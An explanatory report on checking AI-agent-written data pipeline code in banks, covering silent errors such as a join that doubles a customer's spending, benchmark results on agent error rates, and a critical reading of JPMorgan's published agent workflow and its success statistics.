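# Assurance of AI-generated code in bank data pipelines

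## How agent-written code enters a bank's data pipeline

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that reads data, transforms it and writes the result for other programs or reports to use. In a bank, the data is mostly card purchases, account movements and customer records. The programs clean these, match them to one another and add them up, often daily, and the resulting tables feed marketing systems, lending models and official returns. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this code, but banks now use agents to write some of it. Agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Assurance means establishing, before such code runs on real customer data, that it does what the bank needs.

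### A job that doubles a customer's spending

An example is a small program that runs once a day and totals each customer's card spending. It reads one table with a row for each purchase and another that lists the bank's current customers. The program first joins the tables by pairing each purchase with every customer row that has the same customer number. This drops purchases with no match, such as those of people who have left the bank. The program then adds up the amounts for each customer number.

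Customer A made purchases of 40 and 60, so the right total is 100. But the customer table lists A twice, perhaps because A moved house and the table kept both addresses. The join matches each purchase to both entries and produces four rows.

| Customer | Address on file | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A | old | 40 |
| A | new | 40 |
| A | old | 60 |
| A | new | 60 |

The sum is 200. The job writes that figure into the output table and finishes normally, because every operation was valid. Engineers call this a silent error, a fault that lets a program write wrong data without reporting an error. The output also looks plausible, because it has the expected one row for A, the amount is a number, and plenty of people spend 200 in a day.

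### What the total feeds

The harm caused by the 200 depends on how the table is used next. It may feed a recommendation model, a program that picks which offers to show each customer. *Towards Reliable ML Feature Engineering via Planning in Constrained-Topology of LLM Agents* (Thakur, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at JPMorgan Chase write code for models of this kind, which serve about 120 million users. The code computes features, the columns of numbers that a model takes as input, and some of those features come from card and account transactions. With a doubled total, the model may show A a discount that suits a bigger spender. A ignores it, a shop may lose a sale, and A gets another offer the next day.

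A credit model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, could take the same column as input. A mistake there can last as long as the loan. Doubled spending might make A look prosperous or overstretched, depending on how the model uses the number, and the bank then lends too much, refuses the loan, or charges the wrong price. The harm is greater if the duplicates cluster in one group of customers, because the errors no longer cancel out across the loan book. In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Pedro Machado named retail credit and customer segmentation as areas where the quality and origin of data are particularly critical (Machado, 2026). Machado, who represents the European Central Bank (ECB) on the board that supervises the euro area's large banks, was worried about bias in historical records, which can threaten a bank's soundness if it leads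 the bank to systematically underestimate or misprice risk. A join that doubles the spending of everyone who has recently moved could have a similar effect, even if the records are fair.

Reports to supervisors add up positions across the whole bank, so one customer's extra 100 is too small to notice in the total. But if the join in a job that sums card debts repeats the mistake for every customer with two addresses, the bank overstates its lending, and nobody can see that from the total alone. Someone then has to trace the cause, correct the figure and file the report again. Data for these reports are slow to put in order even without agents. At Citi's *2026 Investor Day* (2026), the chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that 90% of the programmes in the bank's long overhaul of its systems and controls had reached or nearly reached their target state. The remaining work was mainly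 on the governance of data for regulatory reporting.

These uses can draw on the same data. *Letter to Shareholders*, by JPMorgan's chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), lists credit, fraud and personalization as the areas where machine learning and AI already deliver measurable value for the bank. An engineer who builds a spending total for offers may later find a credit team using it, and checks that were reasonable for offers may be too light for loans.

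### From written request to release

Suppose the marketing team wants the daily spending total as a new feature. In the JPMorgan workflow, somebody first writes the request as a structured text file with the feature's name, the columns it draws on, a description of the calculation, the columns that identify a row, and where the output should go. A second file describes the available datasets, and a third gives the location of the team's existing code and written conventions.

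Agents carry out most of the steps from here. One writes the configuration file, a text file that specifies which data a program reads, which columns it uses and where it writes the output. Keeping these details out of the program lets a team run the same code in different settings, so JPMorgan's templates have separate storage locations for development and for production, the live systems that process real data. Another agent searches the team's code for functions worth reusing, and a third drafts an outline of the script with its logic in plain English.

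A coding agent then turns the outline into a PySpark script. Spark is software that spreads a very large table over many computers and has them work on it in parallel; PySpark is the version that engineers control from the Python programming language. A PySpark job is one run of such a script. The heart of the spending job takes four lines, in which `F.sum` is Spark's function for adding up a column:

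```python
totals = (purchases
    .join(customers, "customer_id")
    .groupBy("customer_id")
    .agg(F.sum("amount").alias("card_spend")))
```

These lines look normal, and the fault appears only when they run on a customer table that lists someone more than once.

Agents also write the unit tests. A unit test runs one piece of code on a small invented input and compares the result with an answer fixed in advance. For example, a test might give the job purchases of 40 and 60 for customer A and check that the total is 100. Tests should not depend on the bank's real tables, so they use mocks, which return prepared data when the code tries to read the real ones. If the mock customer table lists A once but the real table lists A twice, the test passes and the job still writes 200 when it runs on the real data.

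The software runs the script and the tests, and when something fails, the agents read the error and try again. A language model serving as the planner selects which agent acts next and can send questions to a human developer. Once the agents' work meets the workflow's criteria, the files go into a pull request, which is a proposal to change the team's shared code. The pull request shows every altered line so that colleagues can comment on the change, approve it or reject it.

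The workflow that Thakur and colleagues describe ends with the pull request, after which the bank's ordinary procedures apply. In *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*, Reeves (2026), Deutsche Bank's head of engineering platforms, writes that the bank never lets developers deploy AI-generated code without review and that developers remain accountable for every line. Reeves adds that language models now help materially with the reviewing, so a human reviewer may be reading an agent's code alongside another model's comments.

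After approval, the bank installs the code on its live systems. This step is the production release, and from then on the job runs every day on real purchases. A gate is any check that work must pass before it may go to the next step. By this point the spending job has passed several gates, including the unit tests and the review.

Other banks give agents more freedom. American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* gives the example of a developer who tells Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, to upgrade a software library. Devin reads all the code in the repository, works out which files have to change, tests the likely effects and presents its findings. In the JPMorgan workflow, by contrast, the planner can only pick the next agent from those that a fixed map allows to follow the current one.

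### Verification and validation

Showing that a program is right takes two checks. Verification checks that the code meets its specification, the written account of what it must do, and validation checks that the specification describes the right thing to compute.

If the specification is "total card spending per customer", then 200 fails verification, because A spent 100. Suppose the join is then fixed and A returns the item that cost 60. The job adds up purchases and ignores refunds, as its specification requires, so it writes 100 and passes verification. Validation concerns whether 100 is useful, and the answer may differ between teams. Marketing may well want to know what A chose to buy, while a credit team would probably prefer the 40 that A ended up paying.

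Whether a fault is in the code or the specification depends on how the specification is worded. A specification can describe a procedure instead of a result, for example "join purchases to customers on the customer number, then sum the amounts". Code that follows this procedure exactly writes 200 and conforms to the specification. The fault is then in the specification, so comparing the code with it will not expose the fault. JPMorgan's request file has a free-text field for the computation logic, which can hold a description of either a result or a procedure.

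The same workflow has a sensible requirement that can miss the fault. Its prompts require the agents to join datasets so that the primary keys, the columns that identify a row, are unique for each record in the final dataset. In the spending job the key is the customer number, so the output must have a single row for A. An agent can produce that row by removing A's second entry before the join, which gives 100, or by letting the sum combine four rows into one, which gives 200.

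An agent can do a good deal of verification because the specification is among its files. Validation requires knowing how a team will use the number, and often only the person who requested it knows that. The JPMorgan planner's prompt allows for such gaps in the agent's knowledge. One of its examples of a good question for the human developer is how a dataset marks missing values, since some fields leave them empty and others use 0. In card spending data, a 0 could mean either that a customer bought nothing or that the bank has no data on that customer's spending.

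The literature does not always distinguish validation from verification. For example, Thakur and colleagues require that a configuration file "pass validation", but they mean that it must fit a format the team has defined, which is a narrow form of verification.

### How much code banks write with AI

In a speech, Machado reported that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use some form of AI, but that figure covers fraud detection and credit scoring as well as software. Machado counted IT operations, with coding as one example, among the three main areas where banks increasingly deploy generative AI.

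The figures for code come from individual banks and are hard to compare. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 coders used AI to write around 35% of the bank's code in 2025. A later NatWest page, *Harnessing AI as a core enabler of business strategy*, gives more than 40% for the same year. Neither explains what counts as code written with AI, which could be anything from a line completion that a developer accepted to a whole file, so the two figures may reflect different definitions.

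Other banks report hours saved or efficiency gains among their developers. Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform*, part of its annual report for 2025, says that 30,000 developers have AI tools that free about 100,000 hours a week, or a little over three hours for each developer. Fraser gave investors the same total but attributed it to AI-assisted code reviews, a narrower activity. According to Reeves, developers at Deutsche Bank went within a year from reporting savings of 1.5 to 2.5 hours a week to tenfold gains on some specific tasks. Bank of America's *AI Adoption by BofA's Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025) reported efficiency gains of more than 20% among its developers. At JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, named software engineers among the groups on which the bank is concentrating its AI effort.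 All of these figures describe output or speed across a whole bank, with no separate share for data pipelines. They also don't measure whether the code is correct, since a developer can save time on code that wrongly doubles a total.

Banks have more recently begun to move from assistants, which suggest code as a developer works, to agents, which take on whole tasks. NatWest Group said in early 2026 that it was rolling out agent-led engineering across the bank, after trials in its financial crime work and in one of its subsidiaries had raised productivity tenfold. Goldman Sachs began with a pilot of Devin. Its chief executive, David Solomon, said the bank's engineers would supervise it, Banking Dive reported.

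Banks differ on who should have AI coding tools. Goldman had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but by November 2026 it was restricting the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). The bank cited productivity and risk management. BNY lets staff in general build applications on an internal platform, which has its own controls and now runs more than 400 AI-enabled applications. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 people, all developers, and holds each responsible for the code they commit.

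## Errors in agent-written pipeline code and how often they occur

The doubled card total was a silent error. Many other errors stop the program, and the bank usually loses only the time it takes to fix them. A published error rate for agents is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which errors it counts. It helps to sort errors by how they are detected.

### Four kinds of error

Some code does not parse, meaning the computer cannot read it as a program. If the spending script were missing one bracket, Python would reject the file before reading any purchases. In *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025), agents built data pipelines, and one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote misformatted code in 28% of tasks. In one case, the code had a stray curly brace at the end.

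Other code parses but crashes when it runs. The spending script joins two tables on `customer_id`. If the column is named `cust_no` in the bank's customer table, Spark stops with an error and writes no output.

A program can also finish but write output with the wrong structure, for example with a column missing or text in place of numbers. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), agents were asked for a comma-separated file. Some labels contained commas, and in several attempts the agent didn't put quotation marks around them, so rows under a five-column header had six or eight fields. A schema check, which tests whether a file or table has the required fields and data types, catches this error even if nobody knows the correct values.

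The most troublesome output has the right shape and wrong values. Joins that duplicate rows can cause this, as can careless treatment of missing values, which databases mark with a null. Suppose a customer spent 300 in July and 300 in September, and the bank lost the card data for August. The average over the known months is 300, but code that treats the null as zero gives 200, so the customer seems to have cut back.

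Date boundaries cause similar trouble. A job that totals September's purchases might keep everything dated up to `2026-09-30`. If the column also records the time of day, the software treats that date as midnight at the start of 30 September, so purchases made later that day are left out of the total.

Rerunning a load can also duplicate rows. If a job appends the day's purchases to a table and an operator restarts it after a network fault, it may add the same purchases again. Jin and colleagues saw agents cause this error by triggering the same load repeatedly, so a source with 100 rows could produce a table with 300. One agent did this in 12 of 100 tasks.

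All of these tables would pass a schema check. To find the fault, someone has to know or independently work out roughly what the numbers should be.

### Code that fails to run

In 2025 it was still uncertain whether a generated pipeline would start at all. *Prompt2DAG* (Alidu, Ciavotta and De Paoli, 2025) tested 13 language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on written descriptions of five pipelines, one of which added coordinates and weather data to a marketing table. The models had to write a script for Airflow, a program that schedules a pipeline's steps and runs them in order. The study used four generation methods, for a total of 260 attempts.

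When the model wrote the script directly from the description, 29.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 66.2% when the model first worked out the pipeline's structure in stages, and to 78.5% when it also had a template to follow. The most reliable method, at 92.3%, used the model only to analyse the description and generated the script from a fixed template. Failed scripts were shorter on average than successful ones, which Alidu and colleagues take as a sign that many were incomplete.

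These rates mostly cover code that does not parse or load. Once Airflow accepted a script, the researchers scored its style, its structure and a dry run that simulated its steps. They did not compare any output with the correct result. The models also did not write the code that transforms the data, because that code came in ready-made containers.

Agents that can run their own code now avoid most crashes. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested 16 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card. This setup lets an organisation keep its data in-house. The 15 tasks came from an urban mobility project and included cleaning a bus timetable and linking museums to their nearest stops. Each configuration attempted each task five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 3,600 attempts. Hidden checkers tested the output files for structure,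 values and the conventions of the field.

In the barest condition, the model had to deliver everything in one answer. In another it also received a summary of the input files. In the third it had a workspace in which it could read files, run code, see the errors and try again. The researchers published a breakdown of failures for eight configurations from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 600 attempts per condition. Regrouped roughly by the kinds of error above, the failures look like this:

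| What went wrong | One answer, no tools | Workspace with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Script crashed | 158 | 2 |
| Output had the wrong shape | 36 | 33 |
| Output had wrong values or broke a rule of the task | 139 | 45 |
| Agent did not deliver complete work | 5 | 35 |
| All failures | 338 | 115 |

Crashes almost disappear, because a crash comes with an error message the agent can act on. Wrong values fall by about two thirds, since an agent that looks at its own output will notice some of them. Output of the wrong shape barely declines, although a schema check would be easy to run. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that before submitting their files, agents reread them with the same software that the next program will use.

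Agents lose this advantage when they cannot run what they write. One task required a query to Wikidata, a public database, but the workspace had no network connection. That task accounts for 26 of the 115 failures with tools, and nine of its queries did not parse. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, accounts for 67 of the 115 failures across all tasks. The best configuration passed 98.7% of its attempts with tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far larger model used over the internet for comparison, passed all 15 tasks with tools, but tried each only once.

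### Code that runs and is wrong

ELT-Bench shows wrong values more clearly because its scoring compares whole tables with reference answers. In its extract, load and transform (ELT) tasks, an agent must copy data from sources such as databases and files into a central warehouse, then write SQL queries that turn the raw tables into ones ready for analysis. The benchmark has 100 pipelines, with 835 source tables and 203 target tables.

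Loading counts as successful if every table in the warehouse has as many rows as its source. This check catches a load that ran three times but would miss one that garbled the values. A target table counts as correct only if every required column matches the reference. In April 2025 the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loaded the data successfully for 57% of the pipelines and got 3.9% of the target tables right.

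A year later, *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using SWE-Agent, software from the original study that gives a model its tools. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-Agent had loaded 37% of the pipelines and produced two correct target tables (about 1%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it loaded 96% and produced 46 correct tables (22.66%). Because only the model had changed, this is better evidence of progress than any comparison with Prompt2DAG, which used different tasks and scoring.

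Zanoli and colleagues then examined why so many tables still failed. An agent analysed all 660 columns that did not match the reference, and a data engineer inspected its reports. A third of the mismatches, 218 columns, were due to flaws in the benchmark. For example, the agent had computed a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference gave the same figure as 4.41 per cent. In another database, the column for posts by the "most influential user" matched the reference only if the query selected users with a reputation score of exactly 995, although others had scores above 87,000. The original paper has a smaller error of this kind, as it describes a column that marks directors with "at least 10" films, but the query printed with it requires more than 10.

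The team made the scoring script more tolerant and removed 30 columns whose reference answers it could not trust. The same agent then got 66 of the 203 tables right (32.51%). A second agent, built differently on the same model, also got 66 right, though not all the same ones. A table counts as wrong if even one column is wrong, and SWE-Agent got 84% of the eligible columns right.

The remaining 442 mismatches were the agent's own errors. Faulty query logic caused 221 of them, and using the wrong type of join caused 157. Some queries returned one winner where several had tied. Others searched for "USA" in data that used "United States", which omits rows without producing an error message.

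The results of this benchmark also separate fairly cleanly into pipelines that failed to finish and pipelines that finished with wrong output. Four of the 100 pipelines did not load correctly, and in six more the agent stopped before creating a required table. Another 81 produced tables that failed the original scoring. Errors in the benchmark alone caused 12 of these failures, which leaves 69 pipelines that ran to the end and contained at least one error by the agent. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, but silent errors would not necessarily be a smaller share of their failures.

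### Silent errors among low-scoring runs

*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tasks closer to the spending job. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese internet company Tencent, turned production code written by professional data engineers into 100 tasks for five data-processing systems, including PySpark. For each program, a language model reconstructed a written request and invented input tables. Experts then made small changes to the program that still let it run, and the team revised the inputs until the changed program's output differed from the original's. Revising the inputs matters for errors such as the doubled total, because a faulty join gives the right answer when no customer appears twice in the customer table.

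Each of 16 models attempted every task once. GPT 5.5 had the highest average score, 74.9 out of 100, and GLM 5V Turbo the lowest, 60.3. On the PySpark tasks Claude Opus 4.8 led with 83.8. It would be a mistake to read these numbers as the share of tasks that a model got right, because the scoring gives partial credit. For most tasks the formula is

score = 0.7 × output + 0.3 × process,

where the process part rewards habits such as inspecting the data first and checking the result afterwards. In a task on forecasting computing capacity, numerical accuracy makes up 40 of the 100 points for output. An agent that got every number wrong and everything else right could earn 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72 points, close to the best model's average.

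Meng and colleagues examined the 292 of 1,600 runs that scored below 50. In 102 of them, the program finished without an execution error but wrote a table with a wrong result. The other 190 raised at least one execution error. So at least 6.4% of all runs ended in a silent error. The true figure could be much higher, because the researchers did not sort the remaining 1,308 runs this way, and the scoring formula allows wrong numbers in many of them. Any run in which the agent hit an error, recovered and then wrote a wrong table would presumably also be among the 190.

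Seventy-nine runs scored zero only because they ran out of time. GLM 5.2 ran out of time on 22 of its 100 tasks and came eleventh with an average of 68.8, but it averaged 82.1 on the runs it completed, the highest such average of any model. A bank might reasonably prefer such a model to one that always produces output, because an engineer will notice a missing table but may not notice a wrong one.

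Language models do not reliably find these errors by reading the code. The researchers had two models grade Claude Opus 4.8's work from the text alone, using the same criteria as the scoring scripts. The scripts, which check actual results, gave an average score of 74.3, while the models gave averages of 82.1 and 84.4. On some tasks that process a continuous stream of events, the models gave about 90 points to work that the scripts had scored at 17.

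Results also vary from one attempt to the next. In a separate test with three runs per task, Tencent's own model Hy3 solved 75.5% of tasks at least once but only 49.0% in all three runs. A bank that likes an agent's code from a single attempt has therefore learned more about that code than about what the agent will write next.

### What carries over to a bank

None of these benchmarks reproduces a bank's private tables and conventions. García-Carrasco and colleagues expect the benefit of a workspace to carry over to other fields wherever an agent can run its code and inspect the result, but they do not expect the same pass rates. Both expectations seem right for banks. An agent with realistic data to run on should rarely hand over code that crashes, but how often its numbers are wrong will depend more on the bank's own tables and conventions.

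Zanoli and colleagues accepted 0.0441 in place of 4.41, which is fair when the task does not specify a format. But if a lending model expects an interest rate in per cent, the same choice makes the rate a hundred times too small. The researchers also excused agents that wrote zero for a missing value when no documented rule covered it. Their count of genuine errors in handling nulls, 4 out of 442, therefore probably understates how often an agent would mishandle them in a bank, where a wrong guess has consequences even if nobody documented the rule.

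Undocumented rules are harder still. Before discarding the 30 doubtful columns, Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write queries for them independently. On average, two engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and for six columns all three differed. A bank usually cannot drop such columns the way a benchmark can. If an old report leaves out certain accounts for a reason nobody wrote down, the new code may have to leave them out as well.

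Published figures may understate how often agents fail because they lack domain knowledge. Zanoli and colleagues attributed only 16 of the 442 agent errors to such gaps. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark of questions that draw on several databases, 90% of failures came from wrong plans or wrong code and the rest from choosing the wrong data. But the agents in ELT-Bench-Verified had descriptions of the tables and columns, and García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote every rule that their checkers enforced into the prompt. Where column names are cryptic and only a few employees know the rules, missing knowledge could well cause a larger share of failures. Scores alone would not show this because, as *DataTrace* (2026) points out, a benchmark that grades only the outcome cannot separate poor SQL from a failure to find the relevant evidence. JPMorgan's failure rates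 are more relevant here, since its agents work from a team's own code and conventions.

Written conventions help mainly when the agent reads them before it starts writing. In one analysis by Jin and colleagues, an agent that read the documentation before writing its configuration succeeded in 21 of 27 tasks. When it wrote first and consulted the documentation after an error, it succeeded in fewer than one in ten, because it fixed only the fault reported in the error message.

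*SynthCorp* (2026) comes closer to a private setting. It contains data from seven invented organisations, including a bank, along with documents such as policies, data dictionaries and notes on past migrations. But language models generated this material, so another model may find its conventions easier to guess than those a real bank has built up over decades.

A bank's pipeline also has to keep working after it is tested. The benchmarks described here mostly judge the output of a single run, so a job can pass on an ordinary day even if it drops the last day of the month or doubles its rows when someone restarts it. *ArrivalBench* (2026) describes this problem in its subtitle, "Agent-Generated Data Pipelines Are Correct Once and Wrong Under Time".

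## JPMorgan's published agent workflow and its results

The JPMorgan workflow produces only PySpark scripts that compute features for recommending offers to customers. The features draw on customers' responses to offers and on their card and deposit-account transactions. Thakur and colleagues posted a paper describing the workflow on 15 January 2026, with the agents' prompts in an appendix. The paper does not cover credit models or supervisory reports, where a wrong number could do more damage.

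The researchers start from the premise that a coding agent often can't tell immediately whether its work is right, because Spark jobs take time and a mistake in a configuration file may show only when another program reads the file. In their view, agents that choose their steps freely tend to wander and coordinate badly, while agents that follow a rigid sequence can't go back and repair an earlier step. As a compromise, they use a planner that chooses its own path through a fixed set of possible steps.

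### From three files to a pull request

Every task starts with three files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The feature specification describes the table that the team wants. For the daily spending total, it might contain these lines, along with details of where to store the output:

```yaml
name: daily_card_spend
primary_keys:
  - name: customer_id
    source_columns:
      - purchases.customer_id
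features:
  - name: card_spend
    source_columns:
      - purchases.amount
    computation_logic: total card spending of each current customer
    feature_description: daily card spending
```

The data registry gives the location, file format and columns of each available dataset. The run file points to the team's code and conventions, and sets which language model does the planning and how many steps it may take.

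Thakur and colleagues use the term "actors" for the agents and tools that do the work. Before each step, the planner receives the status of every actor, the earlier outputs and errors, and the fixes tried so far. It replies with the next actor, a reason of up to 50 words and instructions of up to 150 words. An ordinary program, the executor, adds the standard inputs, runs the actor and collects the result.

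| Actor | What it makes | Success criterion | Permitted next actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config generator | Configuration file | The file passes validation and fits the team's format | Utils retriever, code template generator |
| Utils retriever | List of existing functions to reuse | It runs without error | Code template generator |
| Code template generator | Outline of the script | The outline includes all predefined functions | Utils retriever, test case generator |
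| Test case generator | Descriptions of up to ten tests | The tests cover the main paths through the code and check expected outputs | Test case coder, code generator |
| Code generator | PySpark script | The script runs and writes data without errors | Test case generator, code template generator, config generator, test case coder |
| Test case coder | Working tests | More than 80% of the tests pass | Code generator |

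The criteria are deliberately loose for the early actors and stricter for the code generator and the test case coder. The utils retriever, for instance, succeeds if it runs without error, even if the functions it picks are useless for the task.

The planner's prompt adds to the map a rule that the test case coder may run only after the code generator has succeeded. The shortest route through all six actors therefore takes six steps, in this order: config generator, utils retriever, code template generator, test case generator, code generator and test case coder.

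Suppose the configuration file for the spending job names a column `cust_no`, but the table calls it `customer_id`. The file has the right format, so the config generator succeeds, and the error appears only when the code generator runs the script. The planner then has to trace the error to the configuration. The map allows it to send the work back from the code generator to the config generator, but the route forward again passes through the code template generator and the test case generator, so the run takes at least ten steps instead of six.

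An actor that fails can first try to repair its own work up to five times. On each retry, it receives the earlier errors, writes down why it failed, proposes a fix and produces a new version. If the fault seems to lie elsewhere, it can write `TERMINATE` instead of a fix, which returns control to the planner. The test case coder might do this if its tests seem right and the script seems wrong.

The planner can also ask a human developer questions, one at a time. Its prompt suggests this when the description of the data is incomplete or when several fixes have failed. If some of the logic is too complicated, the planner can have the code generator leave a gap marked `TODO` for the developer to fill. The code generator's prompt is inconsistent about this, since it permits a `TODO` where the agent is unsure but a few lines later forbids any. A person may also need to confirm the work of an actor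 that has no explicit success criterion.

The run ends when every actor the planner has called meets its criterion. The configuration file, the script and the tests then go into a pull request.

### Ten tasks without human help

The researchers tested the workflow on ten tasks, each based on a production script for the recommendation model. Five developers had written the scripts. An annotation team made synthetic copies of the data, meant to keep its statistical properties without revealing anything sensitive. Each task came with the developers' script, configuration file and tests as a reference. The researchers used an eleventh task to develop the workflow and left it out of the results.

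Every agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. When the planner requested human help, it received a standard reply that none was available. The results therefore reflect the agents working without human help, and a developer's answers might have helped some of the failed runs succeed.

The researchers compared the planner with two simpler ways of running the same actors. One called them in a fixed order, and the other picked at random from the actors that the map allowed next. The success rate was 0.833 with the planner, 0.600 with the fixed order and 0.333 with random picks.

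The abstract presents these rates as improvements of 38% and 150% over "manually crafted and unplanned workflows". The "manually crafted" workflow is the fixed-order one, in which agents still write all the code. The experiment did not measure how well or how fast people do the same tasks.

Random order is a weak baseline. Once the code generator has produced a working script, the test case coder is only one of the four agents allowed to run next, and the other three redo earlier work. The map also allows a random choice to call the test case coder before there is a script to test.

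The fixed order is a fairer comparison. Unlike it, though, the planner can change the route and writes instructions for each actor, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. It also did not test a single agent with all the files and a workspace, which is how many developers now use coding agents.

### Failures within a run

The paper also reports an actor failure rate for each task, apparently the share of attempts that did not meet the actor's success criterion. The task descriptions below are inferred from the scripts' file names. The scripts use a method called fastText to make "text vectors", which are lists of numbers that represent words.

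| Task | Average planner steps | Actor failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offer redemptions, aggregated | 8.22 | 64% |
| Card transactions | 6.56 | 60% |
| Interactions with offers, aggregated | 8.89 | 49% |
| Deposit-account transactions | 6.11 | 47% |
| Offer redemptions | 6.78 | 42% |
| Offer features | 6.67 | 35% |
| Merchants in offer interactions, as text vectors | 8.56 | 33% |
| Deposit-account transactions, as text vectors | 6.89 | 32% |
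| Interactions by offer category | 7.11 | 29% |
| Card transactions, as text vectors | 8.44 | 28% |

These rates are compatible with a high success rate because the actors can retry. If each attempt independently failed 60% of the time, five attempts would all fail about 8% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat an error such as misinterpreting a column, but retries still help a lot.

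Much of the recovery may have come from retries rather than from the planner changing the route. On the card transactions task, 60% of attempts failed, yet the average run took 6.56 planner steps, close to the minimum of six. Some failed runs may also have stopped early, which would have lowered the average.

Thakur and colleagues link the high failure rates to tasks with a lot of aggregation or with transaction data. Their counts of the operations in each script don't support this well. The task with the lowest failure rate also uses card transactions and has three aggregation steps, while the task with the highest rate has two. The script with the most operations, 25, had a failure rate of 35%. The counts leave out joins, so joins could explain some of the variation.

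A low failure rate can also mean that a criterion is easy to meet. The utils retriever and the code template generator had the most successes, which the researchers attribute to simple criteria and to later actors verifying the work. The code generator and the test case coder failed more often because their criteria require the code to run.

### How precise the success rates are

Thakur and colleagues call their success rate pass@3 and define it as the fraction of successful runs out of three. Under the usual definition of pass@k, given in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes its tests. A task that succeeds in one run out of three scores 0.33 under JPMorgan's definition and 1 under the usual one.

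The difference can be large. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Codex model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. JPMorgan's definition is more useful for a bank, which often has no answer key to identify the correct attempt. But JPMorgan's 0.833 is not comparable with another paper's pass@3.

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.373, 0.490 and 0.471 for the three methods and presents them as a sign of consistent improvement. They don't show that. When every outcome is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the success rate p:

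standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.833 this gives 0.373, and the other two figures follow in the same way.

The number of runs matters more. Three runs of ten tasks would make 30 runs per method, with 25, 18 and 10 successes. For samples this small, the textbook formula for a confidence interval can mislead, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If a task succeeds in three runs out of three, the formula gives an interval from 1 to 1, as though no doubt remained. The Wilson formula, an alternative that the same paper covers, gives roughly 0.44 to 1. Applied to JPMorgan's results, it gives these 95% intervals:

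| Method | Success rate | Interval with 30 runs | Interval with 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.833 | 0.66 to 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Fixed order | 0.600 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Random order | 0.333 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

With 30 runs, the intervals for the planner and the fixed order overlap. If the two methods were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a one in twelve chance of a gap at least this large. The planner is probably better, but 30 runs would be too few to confirm it.

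Each method may have had more than 30 runs. The average numbers of planner steps are all multiples of 1/9. For example, 6.11 is 55/9 and 8.89 is 80/9. Three runs per task would give only multiples of 1/3, so the researchers probably ran the planner nine times on each task. If all nine runs counted towards the success rate, and the other methods had as many, there were 90 runs per method. The planner's lead over the fixed order would then be hard to attribute to chance.

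The ninths also fit a less favorable reading, in which the researchers grouped the nine runs into three batches of three and counted a batch as a success if any run in it succeeded. That would be the usual pass@3, and it would also produce 30 yes-or-no outcomes per method. If the runs were independent, a batch success rate of 0.833 would then mean that a single run succeeded only about 45% of the time. This reading is less likely because it contradicts the paper's definition, but the published figures cannot rule it out.

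Even 90 runs would cover only ten tasks, all from the code behind one recommendation model. Repeating those tasks makes their results more certain but reveals little about how the workflow would do on others. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is relatively small and limits the range of situations they could test.

### What counts as a successful run

The paper does not separately define a successful run. Since a run ends when the actors have met their criteria, the 0.833 figure appears to be the share of runs in which the workflow met its own criteria. The researchers had the developers' scripts and could have compared the two sets of output on the same synthetic data, but they mention this only as a possibility for future experiments.

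The job that doubles a customer's spending could therefore count as a success. Its configuration file is valid, its script writes a table without an error, and its tests pass if the invented customer table lists each customer once. Conversely, a run that produces correct output may fail because the agent's tests are wrong.

Nobody outside the bank can tell how many of the successful runs produced correct tables. In ELT-Bench, Jin and colleagues checked agents' output against reference answers. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it answers), got only 3.9% of the target tables right, at an average cost of $4.30 and 89.3 steps per pipeline. The tasks differed from JPMorgan's and some of the reference answers were faulty, so this figure can't be used to estimate JPMorgan's results, but it is a reason not to assume that the bank's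 successful runs produced correct tables.

Automatic scoring can overstate agents' performance in other kinds of work too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. At JPMorgan, the colleagues who review the pull request judge the work as a whole, but the bank's paper does not report how many pull requests they accepted or how much they had to change.

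### Three weeks to one day

According to the abstract, the workflow cut feature engineering cycles from three weeks to one day in practice. This is the paper's most striking claim for a bank, but it has the least support. The experiment did not measure time, and the paper does not specify when a cycle begins and ends, how many features the comparison covers, or whether the one day includes review and release.

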